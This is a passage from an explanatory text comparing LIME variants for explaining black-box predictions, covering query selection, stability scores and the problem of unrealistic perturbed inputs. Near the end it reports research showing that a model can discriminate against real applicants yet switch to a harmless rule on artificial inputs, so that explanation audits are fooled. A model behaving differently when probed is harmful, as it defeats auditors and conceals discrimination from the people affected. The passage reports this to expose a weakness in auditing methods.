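They derive this rule by asking which query would most reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients. A distant point has little weight in the fit, so its label can't teach the surrogate much. Take two features, measured from the instance, with a remaining uncertainty of 0.1 for the first coefficient and 0.5 for the second. With the default kernel width, three candidates compare as follows:

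| Candidate | *z*ᵀ*Vz* | Closeness weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| (0, 3) | 4.5 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

Focused sampling favours the distant point (0, 3), while EAGLE chooses (0, 1). On six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce uncertainty about the coefficients as much as focused sampling did with 500. This advantage is unsurprising because EAGLE chooses points specifically to reduce this uncertainty. Lower uncertainty also does not guarantee higher fidelity.

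UnRAvEL, an earlier method from Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates its own uncertainty at every point. The next query is the point *x* that maximizes

−‖*x* − *x*₀ − *σ̄ε*/log *n*‖ + *σ*ₙ(*x*)

The last term is the Gaussian process's uncertainty at *x* after *n* queries. The other term penalizes distance from the instance *x*₀, shifted by a random offset that shrinks as *n* grows (*σ̄* is the average spread of the features and *ε* is random noise). The queries eventually concentrate at *x*₀. For a few photographs compared by eye, UnRAvEL's explanations from 100 queries looked similar to LIME's from 10,000.

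### Do the explanations become more stable?

LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, because each run uses new random copies. Researchers often test this by listing the five most important features in each run and calculating the *Jaccard similarity* of the lists. This is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67.

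The original papers report large improvements in stability. Saini and Prasad found that UnRAvEL scored from 0.71 to 0.85 on three classification datasets, compared with 0.17 to 0.48 for LIME. But on one of the two regression datasets, its standard version was slightly less stable than LIME. Slack and colleagues found that their Bayesian methods, with focused sampling, were 53% more stable on average than the original methods.

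Chugh and colleagues retested these methods together in 2026, with mixed results:

| Method | Reoffending | German credit | Census income | Gamma rays | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| US-LIME | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
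| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

BayesLIME was about as stable as LIME on the four tabular datasets and slightly more stable on images. US-LIME, the only method here that targets the oracle's boundary, was clearly less stable than LIME on tabular data. UnRAvEL did worst throughout, although Prasad worked on both papers and both used the census data.

Some of the conflict comes from different tests. Slack and colleagues measured how much explanations change between neighbouring inputs, whereas Chugh and colleagues repeated the explanation of a single input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats these as separate properties, regularity and stability. The two UnRAvEL tests also used different oracles. Such conflicts are hard to settle because code and comparisons between variants are often missing. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues,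 2025), a survey of LIME variants, found no available code for about half of them and many papers that compared a new variant only with the original LIME.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, a method that ranked income as the most important feature for every applicant would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong for any applicant whose prediction depended mainly on something else.

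### Perturbed points that could not exist

All these methods query the oracle on synthetic inputs. LIME changes features separately, so, like TREPAN, it can generate impossible applicants. The oracle's training data contained no such applicants, so its probabilities for them depend largely on how it happens to extrapolate. Those probabilities may be extreme or close to 50%, and we can't tell which from the oracle's calibration on real loans.

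Selecting uncertain points can increase the share of unrealistic points in the surrogate's training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 perturbed applications are realistic, and the oracle's predictions are uncertain for 5% of these and 25% of the 800 unrealistic ones. A sampler that keeps the uncertain points gets 10 realistic applications and 200 unrealistic ones. The unrealistic share rises from 80% to 95%, and the surrogate learns a boundary that hardly any real applicant could cross. A search for the nearest boundary has the same weakness, since the closest change of class may lie among impossible applicants. Focused sampling is also at risk because it favours unexplored combinations of features, some of which are unexplored because they never occur.

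A dishonest lender could exploit this. Slack and others showed in earlier work that a model can discriminate against real applicants but switch to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial, so that LIME explains the harmless rule. Sampling near the model's boundary would not help, because the harmless rule also determines the boundary among artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues expect BayesLIME to be vulnerable if it uses LIME's perturbations. Yadav and colleagues built a system that lets a bank prove cryptographically that an explanation came from the model it actually uses, but they note that this can't stop a bank from training the model to produce innocent explanations.

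The obvious remedy is to generate more plausible inputs. Knab and colleagues list variants of LIME that sample points from a mixture of Gaussians or a neural network fitted to the data, much as Bastani and colleagues did to build whole trees. Fitting such a generator requires realistic data, which an outside auditor who can only query the model may not have.
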